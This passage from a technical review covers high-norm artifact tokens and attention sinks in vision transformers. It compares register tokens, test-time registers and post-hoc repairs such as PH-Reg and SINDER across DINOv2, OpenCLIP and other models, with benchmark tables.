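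The most plausible account combines the last two. High-norm tokens give heads a nearly constant key to attend to, and the corresponding value is close to zero in some heads and a useful constant in others. For classification, there is strong evidence that OpenCLIP Base and the DINOv2 models with registers don't need these tokens to store information about the image. The evidence is weaker for the patch tokens of the original DINOv2 giant, because nobody has replaced whole high-norm tokens with averages in that model. One test would be to swap their values between images and measure the effect on segmentation.

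### How sinks differ between language and vision

| | Language models | Vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Location | first token, in some models also punctuation or words like "and" and "of" | patches that change with the image, mostly plain background |
| First layer with massive activations | 2 of 32 in LLaMA2-7B | 13 of 24 in CLIP Large |
| Size of the largest activations | up to 10,000 times the average | less than about 500 in absolute value |
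| Image or text information | none about later text in the first token | enough to classify the image |

The figures on size come from Jiang and colleagues. The gap matters in practice because values thousands of times larger than the rest are a serious problem when storing a language model's activations at low precision.

Methods for detecting sinks don't always carry over from language models to vision transformers. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes a common rule that counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives is more than $\tau$ times the average. Some work on language models uses $\tau = 1{,}000$. Each query distributes a total weight of one, so with $L$ tokens the average is 1 and the maximum is $L$. No token in a 197-token image could therefore reach that threshold.

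Language models also provide the clearest evidence that a long vector is only one way to make a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) that massive activations and sinks coincide largely because modern transformers normalize tokens before each block. When they removed this pre-block normalization, the two no longer coincided. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) reports a different change to the architecture that greatly reduces massive activations but leaves the sinks in place. OpenCLIP with attention biases is a similar case in vision. Its heads still have something constant to attend to, but it has no high-norm tokens.

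Causal attention partly explains the difference in location. BERT, an older language model, lets every token attend to every other, and many of its heads attend to the markers that separate sentences, so a sink doesn't have to be at the start. Images have no separators or punctuation. A plain patch is perhaps the closest equivalent, because the model can overwrite it while losing little information.

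Under causal attention, the first token of a text can't contain information about the words that follow, so the memory explanation can't apply to it. A patch token can attend to the whole image. This difference in attention, rather than a difference in the sink's function, may explain why high-norm patches contain global information and the first token of a text doesn't.

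## What happens when a model is trained with register tokens?

If attention heads use plain patches as sinks because nothing better is available, an obvious remedy is to add tokens for that purpose. Darcet and colleagues added a few to the input and trained the model from scratch. They called them register tokens because they thought of them as places where the model can store and retrieve information.

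### Extra tokens with no patch and no output

The model adds registers to the sequence right after the patch embedding. Like the [CLS] token, each register starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image. The registers pass through all the layers, and the model then discards them, in both training and inference. With 14-pixel patches, a 224 × 224 image gives 256 patch tokens and one [CLS] token, so four registers lengthen the sequence from 257 tokens to 261.

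The training loss doesn't include a register's output, so a register can affect the loss only when other tokens attend to it and take in its value. Training doesn't specify what the model should put in the registers, and the model could have ignored them and kept using background patches.

*Memory Transformer* (2020) had introduced the same mechanism for machine translation. A six-layer model with ten memory tokens translated better than the standard model, and one with twenty scored higher still, with a BLEU of 25.58 (BLEU measures overlap with reference translations). The paper also describes removing memory tokens at translation time to check whether a trained model uses them. If the translations stayed just as good without any, the memory would only have helped training. A model trained with ten tokens still produced sensible translations with five.

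Darcet and colleagues' new claim was that vision transformers already use some patches as memory, so registers isolate an existing behaviour instead of creating one. They also added the tokens during pretraining. Earlier vision work had added them only during fine-tuning, and they didn't transfer well between tasks.

### Where the high norms go

Darcet and colleagues trained three models with and without registers: a large DINOv2 and a base-size DeiT-III, both on ImageNet-22k, and an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 on licensed images with captions. When trained with registers, none of the three had high-norm patch tokens at the output.

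A DINOv2 model with four registers still had high-norm tokens, but all of them were registers. Their norms also seemed to fall on a few separate levels, unlike those of high-norm patches in models without registers. Darcet and colleagues didn't explain this. One possible reason is that each register starts from its own vector, which is the same for every image. If a register's norm then varies little between images, each register produces its own level.

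To check whether a register also takes over the image information, Darcet and colleagues then repeated the single-token classification probe on Aircraft, where high-norm patches had done much better than normal ones.

| Registers in the model | [CLS] token | Normal patch | High-norm patch | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6 | 15.5 | 73.3 | – |
| 1 | 85.2 | 14.5 | none left | 71.1 |

A classifier trained on the register identifies aircraft almost as accurately as one trained on the high-norm patches did, and accuracy from the other tokens hardly changes. Together with the norms, this is good evidence that registers take over the role of the high-norm patches. It doesn't show that the model uses the information in the registers, and replacing them with their averages left DINOv2's classification accuracy intact.

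Registers also barely changed the results of the probes for local information. The position probe was right 66.3% of the time and the pixel error was 15.9 on the normal patches of a model without registers, compared with 65.8% and 16.0 on all the patches of a model with four registers. So registers neither help nor harm ordinary patches, and any gain in local information must come from the few patches that would otherwise have lost their content.

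High-norm tokens made up 2.37% of patches in the giant DINOv2. If registers change only those patches, a probe that labels each patch separately can correct at most about 2.4% of its predictions. In LOST, however, a single odd patch can become the seed and ruin the result for the whole image. Registers should therefore help LOST far more than they help segmentation or depth estimation.

### Scores with and without registers

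The results mostly follow this pattern. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the model without registers and the second for the model with them.

| Test | DeiT-III | OpenCLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-1 accuracy | 84.7 / 84.7 | 78.2 / 78.1 | 84.3 / 84.8 |
| ADE20k, mIoU | 38.9 / 39.1 | 26.6 / 26.7 | 46.6 / 47.9 |
| NYU depth, RMSE (lower is better) | 0.511 / 0.512 | 0.702 / 0.661 | 0.378 / 0.366 |
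| LOST on VOC 2007, corloc | 11.7 / 27.1 | 38.8 / 37.1 | 35.3 / 55.4 |
| LOST on VOC 2012, corloc | 13.1 / 32.7 | 44.3 / 42.0 | 40.2 / 60.0 |
| LOST on COCO 20k, corloc | 10.7 / 25.1 | 31.0 / 27.9 | 26.9 / 42.0 |

DINOv2 improves on every test, and its LOST score on VOC 2007 rises by 20.1 points to 55.4. That is about the same as the weakest of the three original DINO transformers (55.5) but below the best (61.9). DeiT-III more than doubles its LOST scores and stays about level on everything else. Even with registers, DeiT-III finds fewer objects than OpenCLIP does without them, so high-norm tokens can't have been the only cause of its low scores.

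OpenCLIP's depth estimation error falls by about 6%, the largest relative improvement among the three models. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet hardly changes (59.9% to 60.1%).

Each comparison uses two separately trained models, and the reported scores have no error ranges. Even two training runs of the same design would differ a little by chance. Chance is very unlikely to explain gains of 15 or 20 points on LOST, but it could easily explain differences of a few tenths of a point on ImageNet. DINOv2's gain of 1.3 points on ADE20k is harder to judge without repeated runs. Agreement across the three LOST datasets doesn't help much to rule out chance, since the same pair of models was tested on all three.

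### Why OpenCLIP doesn't gain on LOST

Registers remove OpenCLIP's high-norm patches, yet its LOST scores fall slightly. Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on the keys from DINOv2 but on the values from OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. OpenCLIP's value projection already filters out the high-norm tokens, so LOST's input had no artifacts for registers to remove.

The DeiT-III results also came from values, and they improved a great deal, so the filtering must be specific to OpenCLIP rather than a general property of values.

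The only evidence for the filtering is a visual comparison of maps. Running LOST on OpenCLIP's keys over a whole dataset would be a stronger test. If the explanation is right, LOST should perform poorly with keys from the model without registers and better with keys from the model with them.

Filtering explains why there is no gain, but not why the scores drop by 1.7 to 3.1 points. The drop may just be a difference between two training runs.

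### One, four or sixteen

Darcet and colleagues trained large DINOv2 models with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from the attention maps. It also gave most of the benefit on dense tasks, where performance seemed to peak at an intermediate number of registers. ImageNet accuracy kept improving with more registers. The team used four registers in most of its experiments.

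Four has since become the usual choice, more by convention than because anyone has shown it to be best. *DINOv3* adopted it without testing other numbers because each test would have been expensive. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) also use four by default in *ViT-5*, an updated design of the standard vision transformer, but they tested other numbers. Their base-size model reached 84.16% on ImageNet with four registers and 84.12% with either 16 or 64, practically no difference.

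Registers add little computation. Four registers increase the number of arithmetic operations by less than 2%, and 16 increase it by up to 6%. This roughly matches the increase in sequence length, since adding four tokens to 257 makes the sequence 1.6% longer. The relative increase is smaller at higher resolutions, because the number of patches grows and the number of registers doesn't. Four registers with 1,024 coordinates each add only 4,096 parameters to a model with about 300 million.

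The larger drawback is that the model has to learn to use the registers during training, so applying this remedy to a finished model requires pretraining it again.

### The released DINOv2 models

The DINOv2 team later released versions of its models with registers, trained on the full set of 142 million images. Baxevanakis and colleagues compared them with the original releases on ImageNet, using the official classifiers for both.

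| DINOv2 model | Without registers | With registers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.15 | 81.65 | 0.50 |
| Base | 84.33 | 84.71 | 0.38 |
| Large | 86.12 | 86.80 | 0.68 |
| Giant | 86.90 | 87.29 | 0.39 |

The gains are small but appear at every size, so they are less likely to be due to chance than a gain in a single pair of models would be. Oddly, Small and Base gain about as much as the giant. Neither has high-norm patches even without registers, so removing such patches can't explain their improvement. Registers might help in some other way, or the newer models might have had a slightly better training run. The small models with registers may also have had a better teacher, if they learned from a giant that had registers too.

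Baxevanakis and colleagues also tested whether the discarded registers contain anything useful for classification. They froze the models that had registers and trained new linear classifiers on different combinations of output tokens.

| Input to the classifier | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] and average of the patches | 82.28 | 85.07 | 86.62 |
| [CLS], average of the patches and registers | 82.12 | 84.92 | 86.74 |
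| Average of the patches and registers | 81.60 | 83.44 | 86.58 |

Adding the registers slightly lowers accuracy in two models and slightly raises it in the third, which Baxevanakis and colleagues think may be chance. The [CLS] token and the patches seem to already contain whatever information the registers hold about the image's class. In the last row, the Large model loses almost no accuracy when registers replace the [CLS] token. But no test uses the patch average alone, so one can't tell whether the registers make up for the missing token or the patches are sufficient without it.

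Accuracy also depends on the classifier. On the same frozen Small model, the official classifier reached 81.65% and the newly trained one 82.28%. This 0.63-point difference is larger than the gain from adding registers to the Small model.

Registers may matter more for methods that depend on individual patches. *DINO-QPM* (2026), which builds an interpretable image classifier on top of DINOv2, compared several model sizes with and without registers and reports a significant benefit from registers.

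### Registers and rotary positions

Darcet and colleagues designed registers for models that add a learned position vector to each patch token. Many newer models instead encode position by rotating queries and keys (rotary position encoding, or RoPE). Wang, Ren and colleagues trained three sizes of such a model from scratch on ImageNet and found that ordinary registers slightly lowered top-1 accuracy.

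| Design | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 82.04 | 84.02 | 84.61 |
| Ordinary registers | 81.95 | 83.90 | 84.37 |
| Registers rotated with the same settings as patches | 82.05 | 84.00 | 84.59 |
| Registers with their own rotary settings | 82.16 | 84.16 | 84.86 |

They attribute the loss to a positional bias that arises when the model rotates patches but not registers. A small example shows where such a bias comes from. Suppose RoPE rotates a single pair of coordinates by 0.5 radians for each step along the grid. If the query and the key are the same unit vector before rotation, their dot product afterwards is the cosine of the angle between them.

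| Key | Query at position 0 | Query at position 3 | Query at position 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch three steps further along | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Register, not rotated | 1.00 | 0.07 | −0.99 |
| Register, rotated by 1 radian | 0.54 | 0.88 | −0.42 |

RoPE is designed so that the attention score between two patches depends on their positions only through the offset between them. But the score between a patch and an unrotated register depends on where the patch lies. Two patches with identical content can therefore attend to the same register very differently, even though the register has no location in the image.

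Wang, Ren and colleagues therefore gave the registers a separate rotary encoding. Its frequency base, which sets how quickly the angles change with position, is much higher than the one for patches. They argue that this separates register positions from patch positions and so removes the bias.

The last row of the example suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Rotating a register by a fixed angle changes which query positions give it a high score, but the score still depends on the query's position. A real attention head has many coordinate pairs that rotate at different speeds, so registers with different angles might balance one another out. Nobody has shown this, and the evidence for the new design is its accuracy figures.

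The differences are consistent but small. The separate encoding beats having no registers by 0.12, 0.14 and 0.25 points, and ordinary registers come last at all three sizes. The comparison has no repeated runs and covers only ImageNet accuracy. ViT-5's attention maps also look cleaner than DeiT-III's, but Wang, Ren and colleagues attribute this to registers and rotary positions together, so the maps don't isolate the effect of registers.

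### Four remedies in DINOv3

*DINOv3* (August 2025) combines registers with rotary positions in a much larger model. Before the main training run, the team compared ways to deal with high-norm patches in 7-billion-parameter models. They tried registers, the attention bias that Sun and colleagues had used in GPT-2, and "value gating", which adds a learned vector to the output of attention.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k mIoU | Norms of the patch tokens |
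|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 53.2 | high-norm patches in sky and other plain areas |
| Four registers | 86.6 | 53.0 | no high-norm patches |
| Attention bias | 86.5 | 52.7 | some high-norm patches remain |
| Value gating | 86.3 | 52.2 | no clear outliers, but higher norms overall |

The team chose registers, which gave the cleanest norms and the best ImageNet score. But on segmentation, the model without any remedy did best, by 0.2 points. These differences are too small to rank the methods with confidence. They suggest, however, that high-norm patches did little harm to this model's linear-probe results, whereas Darcet and colleagues had gained 1.3 points by adding registers to DINOv2.

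The models in this test had trained for only 150,000 steps, compared with a million in the main run. In DINOv2, outliers first appeared after about a third of training, so they may do more damage later in training.

Registers also did not prevent segmentation from getting worse during the long run. It declined after roughly 200,000 steps, even though the norms of the patch tokens stayed stable and ImageNet accuracy kept rising. Patches began to resemble unrelated patches elsewhere in the image, and all of them moved closer to the [CLS] token. Stopping this required another loss, called Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model.

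A few coordinates also grew very large in every patch of every image, so no patch stands out in a norm map. Suppressing these coordinates during training lowered performance, but removing them from the trained model made little difference. The DINOv3 team recommends applying the final layer normalization before using the features, because that layer has learned to scale these coordinates down. A clean norm map was therefore not enough for good dense features in DINOv3.

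### Other recent encoders

Registers also appear in models trained on captions and video. In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a 2-billion-parameter Meta encoder trained on billions of images and videos posted on Facebook and Instagram. They report that adding registers to the sequence improves the encoder's performance on video.

High-norm patches would be a particular problem for this encoder because, to save computation, it drops the patches that receive little attention from the [CLS] token at three of its layers. High-norm patches receive a lot of that attention, so the encoder would tend to keep them instead of patches that still hold local content.

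*HIVE-Bench* (2026), which compares image encoders for robot manipulation, passes only each encoder's patch tokens to the robot's controller. It drops the camera and register tokens of VGGT-Ω, a network that processes several camera views together, and the [CLS] and register tokens of the other encoders.

Changes to the standard design spread slowly, however. Wang, Ren and colleagues note that the image encoders of SigLIP 2 and Qwen3-VL, two widely used families of vision-language models, are still essentially the original vision transformer.

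## Can an already trained model be repaired?

Most released vision transformers have no registers, and few users can afford to pretrain a large model again to add them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove artifacts from an already trained model. The lightest repairs edit a few activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. Others train a small block placed after the model, retrain some of its layers, or adjust its weight matrices.

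### A register without training

Jiang and colleagues could move high norms to any patch by editing the register neurons. Their repair moves the high norms out of the image altogether:

1. Append an extra token to the input, with every coordinate set to zero.
2. At each register neuron, find the highest activation on any token.
3. Copy that value to the extra token, and set the neuron to zero on all the others.
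4. Let the rest of the network run as usual.

The starting value of this test-time register hardly matters because the activations it receives are so large. Jiang and colleagues also tried random numbers and the average patch token instead of zero. In both cases, a classifier trained on the register's output scored within 0.1 points of the zero version on ImageNet.

After the edit, the high norm appears on the extra token, called a test-time register, instead of on the patches. The register also holds the same kind of image information that the high-norm patches held. In DINOv2 Large, a linear probe on the register reaches 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as a probe on a high-norm patch in the unedited model.

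The table shows how the edit affects the standard tests. The last three columns give LOST's corloc scores.

| Model | ImageNet | ADE20k mIoU | NYU depth RMSE | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Large | 86.3 | 48.2 | 0.387 | 32.2 | 36.8 | 25.4 |
| with trained registers | 86.7 | 49.1 | 0.382 | 56.2 | 60.2 | 42.3 |
| with a test-time register | 86.3 | 49.1 | 0.378 | 53.8 | 57.9 | 41.9 |
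| OpenCLIP | 77.4 | 40.2 | 0.603 | 30.8 | 35.9 | 23.4 |
| with a test-time register | 77.5 | 40.3 | 0.595 | 30.9 | 35.9 | 23.6 |

In DINOv2, the test-time register matches trained registers on segmentation, slightly beats them on depth and achieves at least 90% of their gain on each dataset used for object discovery with LOST. Adding it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so differences between training runs can't explain the gain of 21.6 points on VOC 2007. This makes the result better evidence about high-norm patches than a comparison between two separately trained models.

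Moving the high-norm patches out of the image leaves ImageNet accuracy at 86.3%, while the model with trained registers reaches 86.7%. If those patches caused the gap, moving them should have closed it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from the separate training run. That would also fit the small DINOv2 models, which have no high-norm patches but score higher when trained with registers.

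OpenCLIP barely changes on any of these tests. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet also stays the same, at 71.3% for the Base model and 76.4% for the Large one. Zero-shot classification is a stricter check for damage than a linear probe, because it uses no newly trained classifier that could compensate for a shift in the features.

The method requires someone to choose the norm cutoff, the layers to search and the number of neurons for each model. Jiang and colleagues mostly tested it on one OpenCLIP and one DINOv2 model. The high norm also remains in the added token, and removing it completely requires replacing that token with an attention bias.

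### Later uses of test-time registers

*Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) independently evaluates test-time registers on SigLIP 2, an image encoder that Jiang and colleagues didn't study. It reports that the problem of high-norm tokens is much more severe in this encoder than in DINOv2. Adding one test-time register stabilized the output, but a second group of outliers could remain, so the procedure needed a second run on the result. Repeating the procedure reduced the outliers consistently and improved the images from a generator trained on the encoder's features. The need for a second run suggests that a single search may not find every neuron responsible for the outliers.

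Hong and colleagues, who automated the choice of layers, used test-time registers to guide an image generator without retraining it. This improved image quality slightly. FID, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, fell from 20.5 to 20.1. When they also optimized the inserted tokens for each image, the number of steps needed to reach a set quality fell from 74 to 52.

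*YARD* (2026) uses a test-time register as a deliberately degraded view of the image, which keeps the scene's coarse content but loses local detail. A vision-language model can compare its predictions from this view with those from the full image to reduce false statements about what the image shows.

These applications show that other teams can create useful test-time registers. They don't independently confirm the segmentation, depth and LOST results, since they measure other things.

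### Changing only the last layer's attention

In *Improving Image Clustering with Artifacts Attenuation via Inference-Time Attention Engineering*, Nakamura, Nozawa and colleagues (2024) reduced the attention that some patch tokens receive from [CLS] in the last layer, but left the tokens themselves unchanged.

One method measures the length of each patch's query vector across all heads and splits the patches into two groups at a cutoff. It treats the smaller group as artifacts and lowers their attention scores to the lowest score that [CLS] gives any patch. After the softmax, much of the attention these patches would have received goes to other tokens.

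Nakamura and colleagues then grouped images by their [CLS] vectors, without using labels, and checked how well the groups matched the true classes. For DINOv2 Base, accuracy on the ten-class STL-10 dataset rose from 75.65% to 82.76%. On three other datasets, it rose by less than a percentage point.

The giant DINOv2 gained only 0.1 to 0.5 points across the four datasets, although it has the most prominent high-norm tokens. DINOv2 Base has two clear groups of query lengths but no separate group of high norms at the output. The method therefore seems to work on high-attention tokens, whether or not their norms are high.

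Some of the gain may not come from suppressing artifacts. Nakamura and colleagues chose the cutoff from the distribution of query lengths. When they varied it on CIFAR-100, accuracy peaked at a setting that also suppressed patches from the normal group. On ImageNet, a nearest-neighbour classifier improved by at most 0.12 points.

The edit changes only what [CLS] takes in at the last layer, so the patch tokens are unchanged. The edit therefore can't help a segmentation model that uses only those tokens.

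### Removing a pattern tied to position

Yang and colleagues targeted a different defect, the grid-like patterns that they had linked to position embeddings. They approximate the model's output as a sum of three parts:

$$\mathrm{ViT}(x) \approx f(x) + g(E_{\text{pos}}) + h(x, E_{\text{pos}}).$$

Here $f$ depends on the image content, $g$ on the position in the grid, and $h$ on both. Separating them requires more than one view of an image, so the method uses many crops, resized versions and mirror images. The content moves from view to view while the position pattern stays in place.

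For example, suppose an image has two patches whose contents, A and B, contribute 5 and 1, and the left slot adds 2 to whatever it holds. The first view gives 7 for A on the left and 1 for B on the right. After a flip, B on the left gives 3 and A on the right gives 5. Both contents score 2 higher on the left, so that difference must come from the slot.

For each real image, Yang and colleagues fit small networks that map locations to feature vectors. One network represents the content and another represents the position pattern. Halfway through the fitting, they freeze the position pattern and add a third network to represent what the first two leave out.

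This is too slow to repeat for every new image, so they use it only to produce training examples. They clean the features of 10,000 images and train a single transformer block to predict the clean features from the original ones. The block runs after the frozen model and adds about 8% to the parameters of a Base model. A user can switch it off at any time.

The block raised DINOv2 Base from 47.29 to 48.66 mIoU on ADE20k, even though its training images came from another dataset. It also raised the version with trained registers from 48.22 to 49.34, so registers had not fixed everything. DeiT-III gained 3.84 mIoU on the same test, but its depth estimates got slightly worse. The share of points with a predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth fell from 72.16% to 71.36%.

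In an ablation (a test that removes parts of a method), Yang and colleagues labelled each pixel on VOC 2012 by comparing its features with labelled examples. The original features scored 65.35 mIoU. Combining many views raised the score to 67.81 without a separate position pattern and to 70.82 with one. Much of the improvement therefore depends on treating some of the noise as fixed to the grid.

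The largest gain was on LOST. On VOC 2007, DINOv2 Base's score rose from 30.8 to 58.0, and the score for the version with trained registers rose from 38.0 to 56.1. DINOv2 Base has no clear group of high-norm patches, so its low starting score suggests that other artifacts can also harm LOST's performance. These scores are hard to compare with others because Yang and colleagues used feature norms to indicate where objects are.

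Yang and colleagues report baseline LOST scores of 30.8, 35.9 and 23.4 for DINOv2 Base on the three datasets, and Jiang and colleagues report the same three scores for OpenCLIP. Two different models are very unlikely to have identical scores on all three datasets, so one of these rows may be a mistake. Anyone who plans to rely on these baselines should rerun both first.

### Training new registers into a finished model

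*Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses shifted views to teach an already trained model to use registers. The method, PH-Reg (short for "post hoc registers"), starts with two copies of the model. One copy, the teacher, stays frozen. The other, the student, gets 16 new registers and learns to reproduce a cleaned version of the teacher's features.

The cleaning takes four steps:

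1. Make ten versions of the image. One is unchanged, and the others are shifted by a random whole number of patches and sometimes mirrored.
2. Run the teacher on all ten.
3. Move each patch's features back to the place in the original image that they describe.
4. Average the features at each place.

This helps because artifacts don't move along with the image content, as Ro and colleagues' shifted crops also showed in CLIP.

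Averaging reduces an artifact but doesn't remove it. Suppose one coordinate should be 2 and an artifact makes it 52 in one of the ten views, so the average is 7. If the artifact was in the original view, averaging cuts the error from 50 to 5. If it was in a shifted view, the original value was already correct and averaging adds an error of 5. The method relies on the improvements outweighing the added errors.

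Cleaning one image takes less than 200 milliseconds, which Chen and colleagues put at roughly a hundredth of the time that Yang and colleagues' fitting needs. The student then processes the original image and minimizes

$$1 - \cos(\text{target}, \text{prediction}) + \mathrm{MSE}(\text{target}, \text{prediction}),$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The first part of the loss compares directions, and the second also compares lengths. Training changes the registers, the position embeddings, the patch embedding and the last transformer layer, and leaves everything else frozen. It needs images but no labels, and it ran for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on four workstation GPUs.

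Each cell of the next table contains the figures for the original model, the model with Yang and colleagues' denoiser, and the model with PH-Reg, in that order. All models are Base size, and DFN-CLIP is a version of CLIP trained on differently filtered data.

| Model | ADE20k mIoU | NYU depth RMSE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.78 / 36.39 / 38.07 | 0.684 / 0.680 / 0.675 |
| OpenCLIP | 37.68 / 36.69 / 39.32 | 0.685 / 0.681 / 0.678 |
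| DFN-CLIP | 36.81 / 35.77 / 39.15 | 0.686 / 0.685 / 0.677 |
| DINOv2 | 47.82 / 48.86 / 48.66 | 0.457 / 0.433 / 0.431 |

PH-Reg improves all four models on both tests. The denoiser does slightly better than PH-Reg on DINOv2 segmentation but makes OpenCLIP and DFN-CLIP worse. Chen and colleagues think this is because the denoiser relies on artifacts staying in the same place, which is roughly true of DINOv2 but not of CLIP. Yang and colleagues' own measurements support this, since their score for dependence on position was 0.44 in DINOv2 but only 0.11 in CLIP.

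Part of PH-Reg's gain on the CLIP models may be unrelated to artifacts. Chen and colleagues gave the teacher a modified last layer, called NACLIP, that makes patches attend more to their neighbours. The student uses MaskCLIP, which outputs the last layer's value vectors directly. On eight segmentation benchmarks where OpenAI's CLIP matches patches to class names without further training, MaskCLIP averaged 32.21 mIoU, NACLIP 39.41 and PH-Reg 41.85. Much of the student's improvement could therefore come from copying NACLIP's better features, so its 2.44-point lead over NACLIP is a fairer estimate of what the cleaning and the registers add.

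The depth results are also less clear when MaskCLIP is the baseline. MaskCLIP had a lower error than PH-Reg (0.665 versus 0.675), but PH-Reg did better on the two other depth measures.

Chen and colleagues varied the number of registers and measured how closely the student matched the cleaned features. With a single register, even the worst-matching 1% of features were closer to the target than the median feature of the original model. Going from four to eight registers helped little. These ablations don't include segmentation scores, so it's hard to say how much of the benchmark gain comes from the registers rather than from retraining the other parts.

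Surprisingly, artifacts in CLIP and OpenCLIP had lower norms than the patches around them. This seems to contradict the high norms that others found in OpenCLIP. The difference may be because Chen and colleagues measured the norms of value vectors. If OpenCLIP's value projection filters out high-norm tokens, those tokens would have value vectors with very low norms.

### Shrinking the singular values

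Wang and colleagues repaired the giant DINOv2 without adding any tokens. They had traced the direction of its high-norm tokens to the largest singular values of the model's weights, so their method, SINDER, writes each weight matrix as $W = USV^\top$, keeps $U$ and $V$ fixed, and retrains only the singular values on the diagonal of $S$. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has about a million entries but only 1,024 singular values, which limits how much retraining can damage what the model has learned.

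Small changes to singular values can have a large effect over many layers. Stretching a vector by a factor of 1.5 in some direction at each of ten steps multiplies its length in that direction by 58, while a factor of 1.1 multiplies it by only 2.6.

For each training image, SINDER finds the first layer with at least three flagged tokens, meaning tokens unusually well aligned with the predicted direction. It then computes a target for each flagged token $x_t$ from the 3 × 3 block of tokens around it:

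$$\tilde x_t = \sum_{t'} c_{tt'}\, x_{t'}, \qquad L = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{t \in D} \|x_t - \tilde x_t\|.$$

$D$ is the set of flagged tokens. The weights $c_{tt'}$ are larger for tokens that are close to $x_t$ and poorly aligned with the high-norm direction, so minimizing $L$ makes each flagged token resemble its more ordinary neighbours. This is usually a reasonable target because most high-norm tokens lie on plain background, but it would be a poor one for a small object that covers a single patch.

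Each step updates singular values only in the layers leading up to the one with the flagged tokens, and leaves the query and key matrices unchanged. Training stops when no more than a quarter of the last 500 images need correction. Wang and colleagues used 30,000 unlabelled ImageNet images, and training took about six hours on one V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017.

| DINOv2 giant | Original | Trained registers | SINDER |
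|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear probe | 86.53 | 87.10 | 86.29 |
| ADE20k, mIoU | 48.83 | 49.03 | 51.11 |
| VOC 2012, mIoU | 83.05 | 83.27 | 84.63 |
| NYU depth, linear model, RMSE | 0.370 | 0.367 | 0.337 |
| NYU depth, DPT decoder, RMSE | 0.242 | 0.234 | 0.249 |

SINDER beats trained registers by about two points on ADE20k and also does better on depth estimation with a linear model. With DPT, a larger decoder that combines information from several layers, it does slightly worse than even the original model. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing high-norm tokens helps simple models most. SINDER may also make the features smoother overall, which would help a linear model but add little for a decoder that can smooth them itself.

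The repair depends on keeping the changes small. When Wang and colleagues retrained all the singular values together with the biases, nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet fell from 83.53% to 6.64%. Restricting the updates to ten layers at a time kept accuracy at 83.51%.

SINDER's success is puzzling if the model needs high-norm tokens as attention sinks. OpenCLIP lost much of its accuracy when its register neurons were turned off without a replacement sink, yet SINDER doesn't provide a replacement either, and DINOv2 loses only 0.24 points. The two models differ, and fine-tuning lets the network adapt. It might, for example, send more attention to [CLS], which is already the main sink in the giant DINOv2's early layers. Measuring attention before and after the repair would test this, but Wang and colleagues don't report doing so.

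### When new registers do nothing

A robotics project shows that adding registers and continuing to train isn't always enough. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to control a simulated robot from three camera images, using a pretrained SigLIP as the image encoder. When they plotted where in the images the model attended while choosing actions, the same few cells were highlighted in every frame from every camera.

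The bright cells were traced to SigLIP's position embeddings. One embedding had a norm of 313, compared with a mean of 22. The 12 brightest cells took 31.9% of all the attention on the images. Unlike DINOv2's high-norm tokens, these artifacts appear in the same positions in every image.

Larchenko and colleagues added eight registers to the encoder for each camera, as well as spare tokens and learned attention sinks elsewhere in the model. Early in the main training run, the registers had barely changed and the same cells still drew the attention. So they edited the model during training:

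1. They set the registers' starting vectors from the position embeddings of the brightest cells.
2. They replaced each of those cells' position embeddings with the average of its neighbours.
3. They reset the optimizer's stored gradient averages for the parameters they had edited.

The loss rose briefly and recovered within a few hundred steps. Afterwards, attention followed objects and the robot's grippers. The published before-and-after maps come from different tasks and use different colour scales, but the change in pattern is clear.

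The new registers probably stayed unused at first because the model already had working sinks, so moving those sinks into the registers would hardly have lowered the loss. A model trained with registers from scratch has no existing sinks to replace. PH-Reg also starts from a trained model, but its loss directly penalizes artifacts in the patch features, so the student can lower its loss by removing them.

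Larchenko and colleagues didn't run a version without these changes. They found the clean maps useful for debugging but have no evidence that the robot succeeded more often.

### The repairs compared

| Repair | Weights changed | Data needed | Evidence | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time register (Jiang and colleagues) | none | about 1,000 images to find the neurons | nearly matches trained registers in DINOv2 Large | little gain in OpenCLIP; settings differ by model; SigLIP 2 can need a second round |
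| Last-layer attention edit (Nakamura and colleagues) | none | images to choose a cutoff | better clustering, mainly on one dataset | leaves patch tokens unchanged; tiny gains in the giant model |
| Denoiser (Yang and colleagues) | none in the model; one new block | 10,000 images | better segmentation in six models | lowers segmentation scores in OpenCLIP and DFN-CLIP |
| PH-Reg (Chen and colleagues) | new registers, embeddings, last layer | unlabelled images | better segmentation and depth in four Base models | denoiser does better on DINOv2 segmentation; role of the registers unclear |
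| SINDER (Wang and colleagues) | singular values | 30,000 unlabelled images | large segmentation gain in DINOv2 giant | slightly worse depth with DPT; collapses if training is too free |
| Registers added in later training (Larchenko and colleagues) | registers and position embeddings edited by hand, then the full model trained | the robot's training data | cleaner attention maps | registers unused until the edit; no measured gain in success |

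## Why does training produce these tokens, and do registers remove the cause?

Registers change where high norms appear, and repairs applied after training move or remove them. Neither approach explains why training produces high-norm tokens. Darcet and colleagues said they couldn't fully determine which aspects of training were responsible.

### What the training objectives have in common

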